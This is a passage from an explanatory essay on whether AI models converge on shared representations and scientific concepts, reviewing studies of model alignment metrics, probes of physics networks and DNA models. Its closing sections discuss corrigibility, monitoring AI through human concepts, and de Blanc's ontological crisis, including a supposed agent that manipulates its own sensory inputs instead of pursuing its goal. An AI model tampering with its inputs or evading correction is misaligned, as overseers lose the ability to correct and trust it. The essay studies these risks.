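Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture went with a random one. They repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers, and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14.

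Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models also agreed much better on which inputs were neighbours than on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on local neighbourhoods only. However, the corrected CKA correlation of 0.45 still shows some global trend.

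Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, and the layers where it is highest tend to set the threshold, even if the best genuine match is elsewhere. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the correction did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. LLaMA-1 came in only three sizes, so its correlations are weak evidence, but the reply leaves global convergence an open question.

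Another of their results also casts doubt on the local trend. In the BLOOMZ family, neighbour overlap at the middle layer rose with model size (a correlation of 0.84) when they first clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell with size (−0.92) when they did not. Because this routine step in preparing the data reverses the trend, the trend is not yet good evidence about the models.

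In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, because it covers the whole set of inputs and uses distances. To separate the two, they compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. More capable models agreed more on which links belonged to the tree, even after the correction, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. They conclude that models converge on global relations but much less on distances. However, a spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared. The trees therefore add little to what neighbour overlap had already shown.

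### Larger samples and finer distinctions

In a small set of pictures, two models may choose the same nearest neighbour for an item because the set contains nothing closer. If it has only two cars, any competent model will pair them. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by looking for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections.

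With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. Two vision models, or two language models, still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Koepke and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared text with video or sound. But when they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable.

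Shi and colleagues point out that a fixed k tests finer distinctions as the collection grows, so part of the drop comes from the test getting harder. They are right, but models of the same kind do much better on the harder test. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points stayed almost the same as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, while the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

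Koepke and colleagues then used pictures that people had sorted into classes, such as breeds of dog. They averaged each class and correlated the distances between classes in a vision model with those in a language model. The correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. When they compared distances between individual pictures, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap.

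These results count more against a single shared representation than against shared kinds. Two zoologists can agree that fifty photographs all show robins but disagree about which two look most alike.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the trend from 2024 had continued. Recent models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not agree more with vision models, and agreement appeared to level off. When language ability was measured with two simpler tests, the trend partly continued. They kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still raise agreement.

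### Models of molecules and materials

Chemists can describe the same molecule in very different ways, which allows a stricter test. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, such as CCO for ethanol, and some use the positions of its atoms in space. Others work with proteins or ordinary language.

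Models that read small molecules as strings agreed with some models that use atomic positions more than any vision model agreed with a language model in Huh's study. These molecules were close to their most stable shapes, which the string largely determines, so the agreement is less surprising. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of string and position models did for small molecules.

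Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the most accurate model. MACE-OFF, a model of small molecules, was an exception. It predicted their energies well but only weakly resembled the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a specialised solution, since another model did much better on a more varied set of molecules. If so, a model can succeed on a narrow task without developing the common representation.

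When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on materials like those in the models' training data, good models agreed closely and weak ones differed from one another. On larger and more complex molecules, neighbour overlap was lower, but global measures showed more agreement, because nearly all the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. Merton observed that scientists sometimes make the same error independently, and these models likewise agreed because they shared a limitation.

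On familiar materials, models that shared training data but not a design were more alike than models that shared a design but not training data. On unfamiliar molecules, models with the same design were more alike. We would expect neither pattern if the structure of matter were the main influence. Most of the materials models also learned from energies calculated with the same approximate form of quantum theory, so their agreement could partly reflect that theory.

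### Extracting features twice from one model

Researchers also look inside models for something closer to individual concepts by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries, called features, often respond to a recognisable subject. If the features are the model's own concepts, another autoencoder trained on the same model should find the same ones.

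Extracting features from the same AI model more than once often gives different results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose extracted about 131,000 features per run from part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The runs shared only about 30% of their features, though some types of autoencoder gave more repeatable results than others. Later that year, Song and colleagues reported that with suitable design choices, matched features from different runs could reach an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

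The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones miss, but that many of their other features combine simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The model was the same each time, so these differences come from the extraction method and do not show that models have different concepts. But they make it hard to compare the features of two models, since a low match might only reflect the method. Genes pose a similar difficulty, because biologists agree about the DNA but can divide it into genes in several ways.

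### Rival explanations of the agreement

Huh and colleagues attribute the agreement to the models all learning about the same world. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute it to overlapping constraints. An Umwelt is the part of the world that a creature can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot. Bosch and colleagues argue that the models tested so far share a human Umwelt, because they learn from photographs that people took of human surroundings, often learn categories that people named, and in some cases have designs that imitate the brain.

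Bosch and colleagues' main evidence is that differences between systems are systematic. Standard vision networks, for example, rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on shape. We would not expect such patterns if every difference were a random error on the way to one ideal representation. However, a weakness shared by many models would also make them differ systematically from people, and it might disappear as the models improved. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal, since sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

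Other critics attribute the similarity between models mostly to their training data, which reflects human choices. Even satellite images and medical scans come from instruments that people designed to record what they considered important. This objection is strongest for language models. A model trained on zoology books that groups dogs with wolves may have copied the grouping from the books, like the second investigator who copies the first. The objection is weaker for photographs, because a photographer chooses what to photograph but doesn't decide how much one robin looks like another.

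Ramidi and Scharp (2026) suggest in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the shared structure could also come from the methods used to produce representations, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. Shi and colleagues found direct evidence that training methods matter. They trained very simple networks to compress and reconstruct data. With ordinary training, none of the 48 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours at any sample size. Adding a standard penalty on large weights made pairs agree reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The effect was weaker in more realistic image networks, which agreed on neighbours without the penalty once they had 250,000 training images.

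### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Existing models usually share data, design and tasks. Researchers could separate these influences by training pairs of models in simulated worlds, where they control everything, and changing one factor at a time.

| What differs between the two models | Agreement should fall if it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which objects and scenes the data include | Shared data |
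| Network design and training method | Shared architecture or method |
| What the models learn to predict or do | Similar tasks |
| The laws of the simulated world | The structure of the world |

The last comparison is a control. If models from worlds with different laws still agreed about the same test inputs, the world could not be the source of their agreement. If agreement persisted through the first three changes together but disappeared with the fourth, the world would be the best explanation. The test would need several values of k, a correction for chance, unfamiliar inputs, and a check that the models had not all lost the same information, as the models of matter had.

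A simulation would still reflect its designers' ideas about what a world contains, so tests with real data are also needed. Bosch and colleagues recommend training models on smell, echolocation and the surroundings of other species, and trying a wider range of designs and goals. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have also hardly studied whether models that predict the results of actions converge.

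Even a clear result would not show what a shared representation stands for. Landau and Keren illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs trigger an internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes does too. The state might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. Even if exactly the same inputs triggered the state in two models, that would not settle which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and whether that use explains the model's successes and failures at a task.

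## Whether AI models learn the concepts of scientific theories

Two models can treat the same inputs as alike without containing any concept a scientist would recognise. A stricter test is to give a model data that a human theory explains, such as the positions of planets, and then look for the theory's concepts inside the model. In some of these tests, researchers can read a concept from the model's representations, and in some they can also show that the model uses it. In others, the model predicts very well but seems to lack the concept.

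### Reading a concept and using it

Researchers usually check whether a quantity is readable by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, to the quantity's known values. They report R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe reproduces. At an R² of 0.9, the typical error is about 32% of the quantity's standard deviation (√(1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.32), and at 0.999 it is about 3%.

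A probe may fit well for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that probes could read several properties of galaxies from AION-1, a model of astronomical data, before any of its main processing layers had run. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that four of six untrained networks with random weights passed a threshold that the same researchers had used before. However, probes can't read every quantity well. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) tested models that learn from images and video, and force estimates from the best one, V-JEPA, had a correlation of only 0.37 with the true values, or 0.44 with a more powerful probe.

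A model may not use a quantity in its predictions even when a probe can read that quantity from it perfectly. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict a pendulum's next position and speed from its current ones. A probe read the pendulum's energy from the network with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the energy reading at one moment with the reading from another moment when the energy was different. If the network used energy, its prediction should have shifted to match, but the correlation between the size of the swap and the shift was −0.01. They found much the same in a fluid model with 158 million parameters.

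When they added an output trained to report how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy, the same swap changed that output with a correlation of 0.97. This is less surprising, since they had trained the added output to extract the energy. Liao and Cao also point out that a network may store a quantity in several places, so it can still use one copy after another is overwritten. Another of their comparisons avoids both problems and shows that how well a network encoded energy depended on its task. A network trained to predict the next state of a wave barely encoded the wave's energy (R² of 0.13), while one trained on the energy itself encoded it almost perfectly (0.99).

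### Planetary orbits without Newton's force

The best-known test concerns gravity. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the force that explains them.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the bodies at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next bin. Its predictions were very accurate, with an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

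Vafa and colleagues tested the network for Newton's concepts by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained model a little further on a new task. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine their later motion. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depend on this state and fine-tuned the network on 100 examples of each. For each quantity, a network that relies on the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

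They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor, although it had seen the true force at 1% of the points. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems and then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for others. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. One formula that the search returned was

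F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

This formula leaves out distance, as do two of the other four they obtained. As a control, they gave the true state to a simple program that copies the most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law every time, so the force data were enough for a learner that already had the right variables.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample of solar systems, which is probably too strong. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one pool of test systems, so the five formulas more likely show that the network's predictions follow no simple law.

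A network can predict a planet's path without computing the force, because the planet's past positions determine its ellipse and the network can continue the curve. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses fitted the data exactly. Newton also had to account for the Moon, the tides and falling bodies, but nothing comparable in the network's data required more than ellipses.

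Tests with the board game Othello show more clearly what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues tested networks that had been trained on lists of moves and almost always proposed legal ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.63 at distinguishing boards that allow different moves, but only 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allow the same moves. It had learned to tell boards apart mainly where its task required it.

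### Two replies

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning had damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbital experiment and tried to read the force from the network without changing it.

| How they estimated the force | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
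| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, a planet's speed and distance from its star became harder to read from the network. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a fair criticism of the test on our solar system, but in Vafa's larger test the stars had different masses and the force law still did not appear.

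Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is, because the model can learn the answer during the test. This happened with simulations of an exploding star, which the original model predicted badly. The unchanged network gave a correlation of about 0.2 with the true energy, and the fine-tuned one gave 0.71.

The law that Internò and colleagues recovered from the unchanged network only partly matches Newton's. It contains a 1/r² term, but it adds an expression involving the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies by the masses. They also did not test whether the network uses the force to predict positions. Their result is therefore compatible with Vafa's. The network contained much of the information about the force but did not use it when it had to learn something new.

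Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the training instead. They found that the 7,000 bins were a disadvantage because the network starts with no information about which bins are next to each other. In Vafa's trained network, a probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and without accurate positions a network can't calculate distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added random noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

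| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions had learned Kepler's description, and the one that saw two had learned something close to Newton's. The reason is visible in the mathematics. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

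A network that sees only two positions already has the first two terms, so it has little left to work out except the acceleration. Acceleration is force divided by mass, and every star in these simulations had the same pull. Liu and colleagues had therefore set a task that almost amounts to calculating the force, and the experiment doesn't test whether a network would discover the role of mass. The network that used Kepler's older description predicted better over long periods, because fitting a whole curve averages out the noise.

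For a single planet, the two descriptions are intertranslatable. With the star's pull set to 1, a planet at distance r moving at speed v follows an ellipse whose longest diameter is 2a, where

1/a = 2/r − v².

For example, a is about 1.79 at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1.2. The two networks agree under the definition of convergence that allows translation. They would differ only on data that one description covers and the other does not, such as data on three bodies of similar mass.

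### Networks compared as theorists

If richer data force a choice between theories, networks trained on more kinds of systems should agree more. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested this with up to 1,000 small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They trained the networks on a mass on a spring, then added a pendulum, a body under gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems.

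Each network learned one function S for each system, and a single rule for calculating accelerations from all of them. Physicists have two standard ways to do this. In both, T is the kinetic energy and V the potential energy. In simple cases the rules are:

Hamiltonian: S = T + V, acceleration = −∂S/∂x

Lagrangian: S = T − V, acceleration = (∂S/∂x) / (∂²S/∂v²)

For a spring with T = v²/2 and V = x²/2, the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian descriptions both give an acceleration of −x, so the data cannot favour either. Yet more than 90% of the networks trained on the spring or the pendulum learned a Hamiltonian-type function. As training added the harder systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. On a double pendulum, a Lagrangian description matched the networks' internal calculations with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for a Hamiltonian one. The rules also became simpler. In one network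 that Fu and colleagues followed closely, the rule for the spring had 20 terms at first but only 6 after the network had learned four systems.

Fu and colleagues answer yes to their title question, but with large qualifications. They gave the networks velocities, but the Hamiltonian rule needs momenta. In relativity, momenta are no longer proportional to velocities, so the Hamiltonian could not have fitted the harder systems, as they acknowledge. They also gave the networks a list of 172 possible terms, built from position, velocity and the first and second derivatives of S. The list included every term that the two standard rules need, so the networks did not have to invent either rule.

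The paper's other evidence of agreement is a strong correlation between the main pattern of activity in different networks. But for the four simplest systems, this pattern mostly corresponds to the acceleration, which all the networks were trained to predict, so the correlation shows agreement in prediction, the weakest form of convergence. The shrinking number of terms is better evidence, because a rule that has to work for several systems has less room for arbitrary choices.

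Variety has had a less clear effect on larger models. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical process under 25 sets of conditions. A model that had grasped the general laws should make good predictions outside its training range. More complex training data and larger models helped in some conditions but did not reliably produce such predictions.

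### The right number of variables

In an earlier experiment, described in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021; journal version 2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a network on video without specifying which quantities to measure. They filmed or simulated nine moving systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame. Each frame consisted of 49,152 numbers. They trained the network to predict the next frames, estimated how many independent variables its representation contained, and trained a second network to compress the representation into that many.

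A rigid double pendulum has four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm, and Chen and colleagues' method gave four. For an elastic double pendulum it correctly gave six. The unrounded estimate for the rigid pendulum was 4.7, as the magazine Cosmos reported, and ordinary rounding would have given five. Chen and colleagues instead rounded to the nearest even number because, in the mechanics humans have developed, positions and velocities come in pairs.

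The four variables differed from the familiar angles and velocities. To recover the angles, Chen and colleagues had to train another network on frames labelled with the true values, and its estimates were still off by about 10 degrees on average. Any reversible mixture of the angles and velocities describes the pendulum equally well, so a different set of variables need not be a different physics, although their university announced the result under the headline "Columbia Engineering Roboticists Discover Alternative Physics" (Columbia Engineering, 2022). Every such mixture has the same number of variables, so two investigators could agree on the number but share none of the variables. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes how later researchers narrowed the choice by requiring the variables to change smoothly over time.

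### Genes and species in DNA models

Biology offers a similar test. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main groups of organisms to predict the next letter in a sequence. Using a sparse autoencoder, its developers found features inside the model that respond to exons, to introns and to the boundaries between them. Researchers at the company Goodfire later reported that the arrangement of bacterial species in the model's representations reflects how closely the species are related.

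Both findings should be compared with simpler explanations. Most introns begin with the letters GT and end with AG, but in random DNA each of these pairs occurs about once every 16 positions, so a feature that finds real intron boundaries must respond to more than these pairs. Related species also tend to use the four DNA letters in similar proportions, so a map of relatedness is impressive only if it is more accurate than one based on those proportions.

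Biologists also seldom dispute exon boundaries, which are part of the gene concept. A model could mark every exon in *CDKN2A* correctly without indicating whether the region is one gene or two. Similarly, a map of relatedness does not show which branches to call species.

### Raw measurements and human text

A model is evidence of independent discovery only if its data did not already contain the concept. Spelda and Stritecky note in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* that earlier programs for automated discovery expressed their results in the established formalisms of each science. They consider such programs poorly suited to finding the alternative theories that Kyle Stanford argues human scientists fail to think of. They put more hope in networks that form their own representations. The networks described here vary a good deal in how far they do this.

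| What the model learned from | What people had already supplied |
|---|---|
| Video of moving systems | The choice of scene, and the pairing of positions with velocities |
| DNA sequences | The choice of genomes |
| Simulated orbits | Separate bodies, coordinates and orbits calculated from known laws |
| Simulated mechanical systems | Positions, velocities and a menu of possible terms |
| Human text | The scientific concepts themselves |

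The last row of the table covers language models. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the path of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of 450 points, without telling them that the numbers were forces. The models' estimates for the other points were mostly poor. Their training text certainly included Newton's law, so they failed to recognise where it applied. Newer models might well succeed, but this would not count as discovering the law independently, because their training text would include it too.

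Language models would be more informative if they were trained only on texts from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training data at 1911 and testing whether the model can arrive at general relativity. Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. The Ranke-4B models, for example, have four billion parameters each and cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946, though their makers intended them mainly for studying the past.

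Such a test would need careful checks for later material, since scanned books often have wrong dates or modern introductions. The questions would also need checking, because they can give away the answer. Even if the model succeeded without such help, the evidence would be limited. Einstein had already published his argument that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects by 1911, so the model would start from his concepts and those of his teachers. Its success could show that general relativity was a natural next step for anyone who had those concepts, but not that an investigator without them would have developed the same theory.

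## What the record predicts for more capable AI systems

Some AI system may come to understand part of the world better than people do, and its concepts might or might not include ours. The history of science is a guide to this only if such a system resembles a later scientific theory. The inference has three steps:

1. As people improved their theories, they kept some concepts, kept others as approximations, replaced some substances with relations, and split some concepts into several.
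2. A more capable model stands to our theories as a later theory stands to an earlier one.
3. Therefore its concepts will stand to ours as later concepts stand to earlier ones.

The first step describes the historical cases fairly, though philosophers did not choose them at random and nearly all come from one tradition. The second step is much weaker. A later theory and a more capable model both predict better than their predecessors, but scientists write theories for colleagues who learned the old one, whereas a model's representations only have to produce good outputs. The conclusion depends on why concepts survived. If they survived because the world makes them efficient, the same pressure acts on models, but it may not if they survived because scientists tried to preserve old laws, as Putnam thought.

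### Where a model differs from a later theory

Most large models are first trained on human text, which pushes them towards our concepts. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger language models more closely match people's ratings of meaning and patterns derived from human brain activity. But text also preserves concepts that scientists have abandoned. A language model can explain phlogiston, so finding a concept inside one doesn't show that the model relies on it to predict anything.

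Developers can also deliberately push models towards human concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made interpretability part of the training objective. They found that representations matched human-understandable concepts better as models grew, over a thousandfold range of computing power. This training resembles the policy Putnam described, and the result is weak evidence about which concepts models would learn without it.

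A system whose senses differ from ours is less likely to converge on our concepts. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) compared networks that received images with networks that received abstract symbols for the same tasks. Because the symbol networks were more accurate, the researchers used versions of them that were about as accurate as the image networks. The image networks still behaved more like people on every feature tested. A system that relies on sonar or chemical sensors might likewise group things differently from us, at least until it had instruments that detect what our senses do.

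A system with more memory also has less need to summarise. According to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an exact description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables such as position and momentum are often enough. A larger system could keep more of the detail. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's latest account of his research, gives the example of methanol. People have no intuitive explanation of why it freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because the answer depends on too many interactions at once. A more capable system might follow those interactions directly, without any concept that a person could learn.

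Only so much detail is worth keeping, however, because collisions in a gas amplify any error in what an observer knows about the molecules. If each collision multiplied the error by ten, an observer who knew a molecule's velocity to 20 digits would lose all of them after 20 collisions, which takes a few billionths of a second in air. Wentworth points out that even a superintelligence would then have to rely on the large-scale variables. Greater capacity therefore weakens the pressure towards shared concepts least where physical processes quickly make detailed knowledge out of date.

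Finally, a model can keep several classifications at once. Ornithologists need one official checklist, but a model can store every published one and use whichever suits the task. A model is therefore less likely than human scientists to discard a concept entirely. A concept's survival is also less informative, because the model may hardly use it.

### Predictions for each kind of concept

A fairly simple calculation should still be able to extract quantities that many separate measurements reveal, such as temperature, from more capable models. The prediction does not require the models to use these quantities, since the pendulum network encoded energy without using it. Evidence against the prediction would be successive models of gases or weather becoming more accurate while temperature became harder to extract from them. Researchers would have to check that the temperature was not equally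 easy to calculate from the raw input.

More capable AI systems should tend to replace substances that scientists know only by their effects with relations between processes, as happened with phlogiston. Nobody can reliably say in advance which of our current substances these are, but researchers could test the prediction on old ones by training models on the weights and gases that eighteenth-century chemists measured, without any later chemistry. Better models should represent smelting as the reverse of calcination, but should differ in what hidden thing, if any, they assign to the metal. The prediction would fail if the better models converged on one substance with the same detailed properties, or if they predicted the reactions better without connecting smelting to calcination.

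Composite concepts such as the gene should split as models become more capable. Where a weak model of DNA has one internal feature for "gene", a stronger one should have separate features for inherited differences and for the sequences that code for products. If successive models kept a single feature even though their tasks required the distinction, that would count against the prediction. The method of extracting features would have to be the same for every model, because larger dictionaries split features even when the model doesn't change.

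Where a boundary depends on purpose, the record predicts that a model's task will affect where it draws the line more than its ability will. Suppose researchers trained copies of one model on the same bird data, some to predict interbreeding and others to trace ancestry. The two groups should agree about birds that live side by side and disagree more about separated populations like the great egrets. If more capable models drew the same line between the egrets whatever their task, the boundary would depend less on purpose than the history of species concepts suggests.

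The first prediction has the best theoretical support, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem explains why such quantities should carry over. Wentworth lists important gaps, however. Natural latents indicate what information a good summary must contain, but reveal little about how a mind will represent it or which laws will connect the variables.

### What five cases are worth

Suppose someone begins with even odds on whether successive investigators converge. They then examine five historical cases, each three times as likely to look the way it does if the claim is true. If the cases are independent, the odds multiply:

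3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1.

If all five cases reflect a single influence, such as a shared education, they count as only one, and the odds are only 3 to 1.

The cases are probably only partly independent. Suppose a case favours convergence 75% of the time if the claim is true and 25% if it is false, and each later case has a 50% chance of repeating the first. If the first case favours convergence, each later case then does so with probability 0.875 if the claim is true and 0.625 if it is false, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 3 for the first case. Five cases that all favour convergence give combined odds of 3 × 1.4⁴, or about 11.5 to 1.

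These odds concern human investigators. To apply them to AI, suppose there is a 60% chance that AI systems follow the human pattern, and that otherwise the historical record is irrelevant and the odds of convergence stay even. If the odds for humans are 243 to 1, the probability of convergence for AI is 0.6 × 0.996 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80.

| Chance that a later case repeats the first | Combined odds | Probability for human investigators | Probability for AI |
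|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 11.5 to 1 | 92% | 75% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% | 65% |

All these inputs are invented, but the calculation shows where better evidence would help most. Only evidence about whether AI systems resemble human investigators could raise the last column above 80%, however many historical cases are added.

A real calculation would also have to include unfavourable cases. If one of the five independent cases favoured the opposite conclusion by three to one, the odds would fall from 243 to 27. The calculation would need separate odds for relations and for kinds, too, since the history of phlogiston supports convergence on relations but counts against convergence on kinds.

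### Which concepts a strong AI would share

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, to the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth expects most human concepts to have reasonably short translations into a strong AI's ontology. People would have to specify a long translation very precisely to get it right. He gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

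Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". His reply to Wentworth is more specific. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons help to predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and much less on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that experiences nothing like effort might classify problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He considers human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) reflective in this sense.

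The historical record is of limited help in this dispute because electrons, temperature and hereditary material are all predictive concepts, and Yudkowsky mostly concedes that such concepts converge. Physicists and chemists have never had to replace a concept like "easy to understand". The closest historical parallel is the concept of species, whose boundaries depend partly on what biologists want to do, and its history supports Yudkowsky's position.

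One reader of the exchange objected that people are part of the world an AI has to predict, so a system that deals with people would need to represent what they value, including values they profess but don't act on. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have some representation of human values, but, as the reader acknowledged, it is no reason to expect the AI to share them. Yudkowsky also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth concerns whether training can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth replied that they probably agree on this, since he doesn't expect ordinary training to do it either, and that Yudkowsky's disagreement on this point is with other researchers.

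The comparison of language models with human brains fits Yudkowsky's distinction. Larger models were more similar to people mainly on meanings involving time and perception, and less so on emotion, agency and social inference. But those models learned only from text, so the gap might come from missing experience rather than anything specific to reflective concepts.

Critics who attribute the agreement between models to human-made data expect it to last only as long as the training data remain human. On this view, a model trained only on simulations of quantum systems or folding proteins might develop concepts with no human counterpart. People who rely on shared concepts would then be relying on current training methods, which developers can change.

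AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, counts against the strongest form of the critics' position. It learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts could be calculated accurately from its internal representations. Many became readable at about the same time as its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The critics can answer that people invented chess, and that there are fewer ways to summarise a board with 64 squares than to summarise nature. A capable system trained on measurements far from human scale would be a better test. Wentworth would expect it to share most human concepts relevant to those measurements, while the critics would not.

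### Goals that depend on a replaced concept

The dispute matters in practice because people want to use human concepts to set goals for AI systems and to monitor those systems. Wentworth himself plans to find a suitable concept inside an AI and direct the system's search for actions towards it. If the system later replaced that concept, the goal would become unclear.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to evaluate its goal. An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own sensory inputs, but de Blanc rejects this because people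 want it to change the world, and it might manipulate the inputs instead.

He proposes translating each state of the new ontology into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The agent then values a new state by the average value of the old states it corresponds to. A program searches for the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to be at the right-hand end. If its goal had been the position next to that end, the five new positions would have had values of about 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 0. The new middle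 position would then have been half as good as the target, although nobody had chosen that value.

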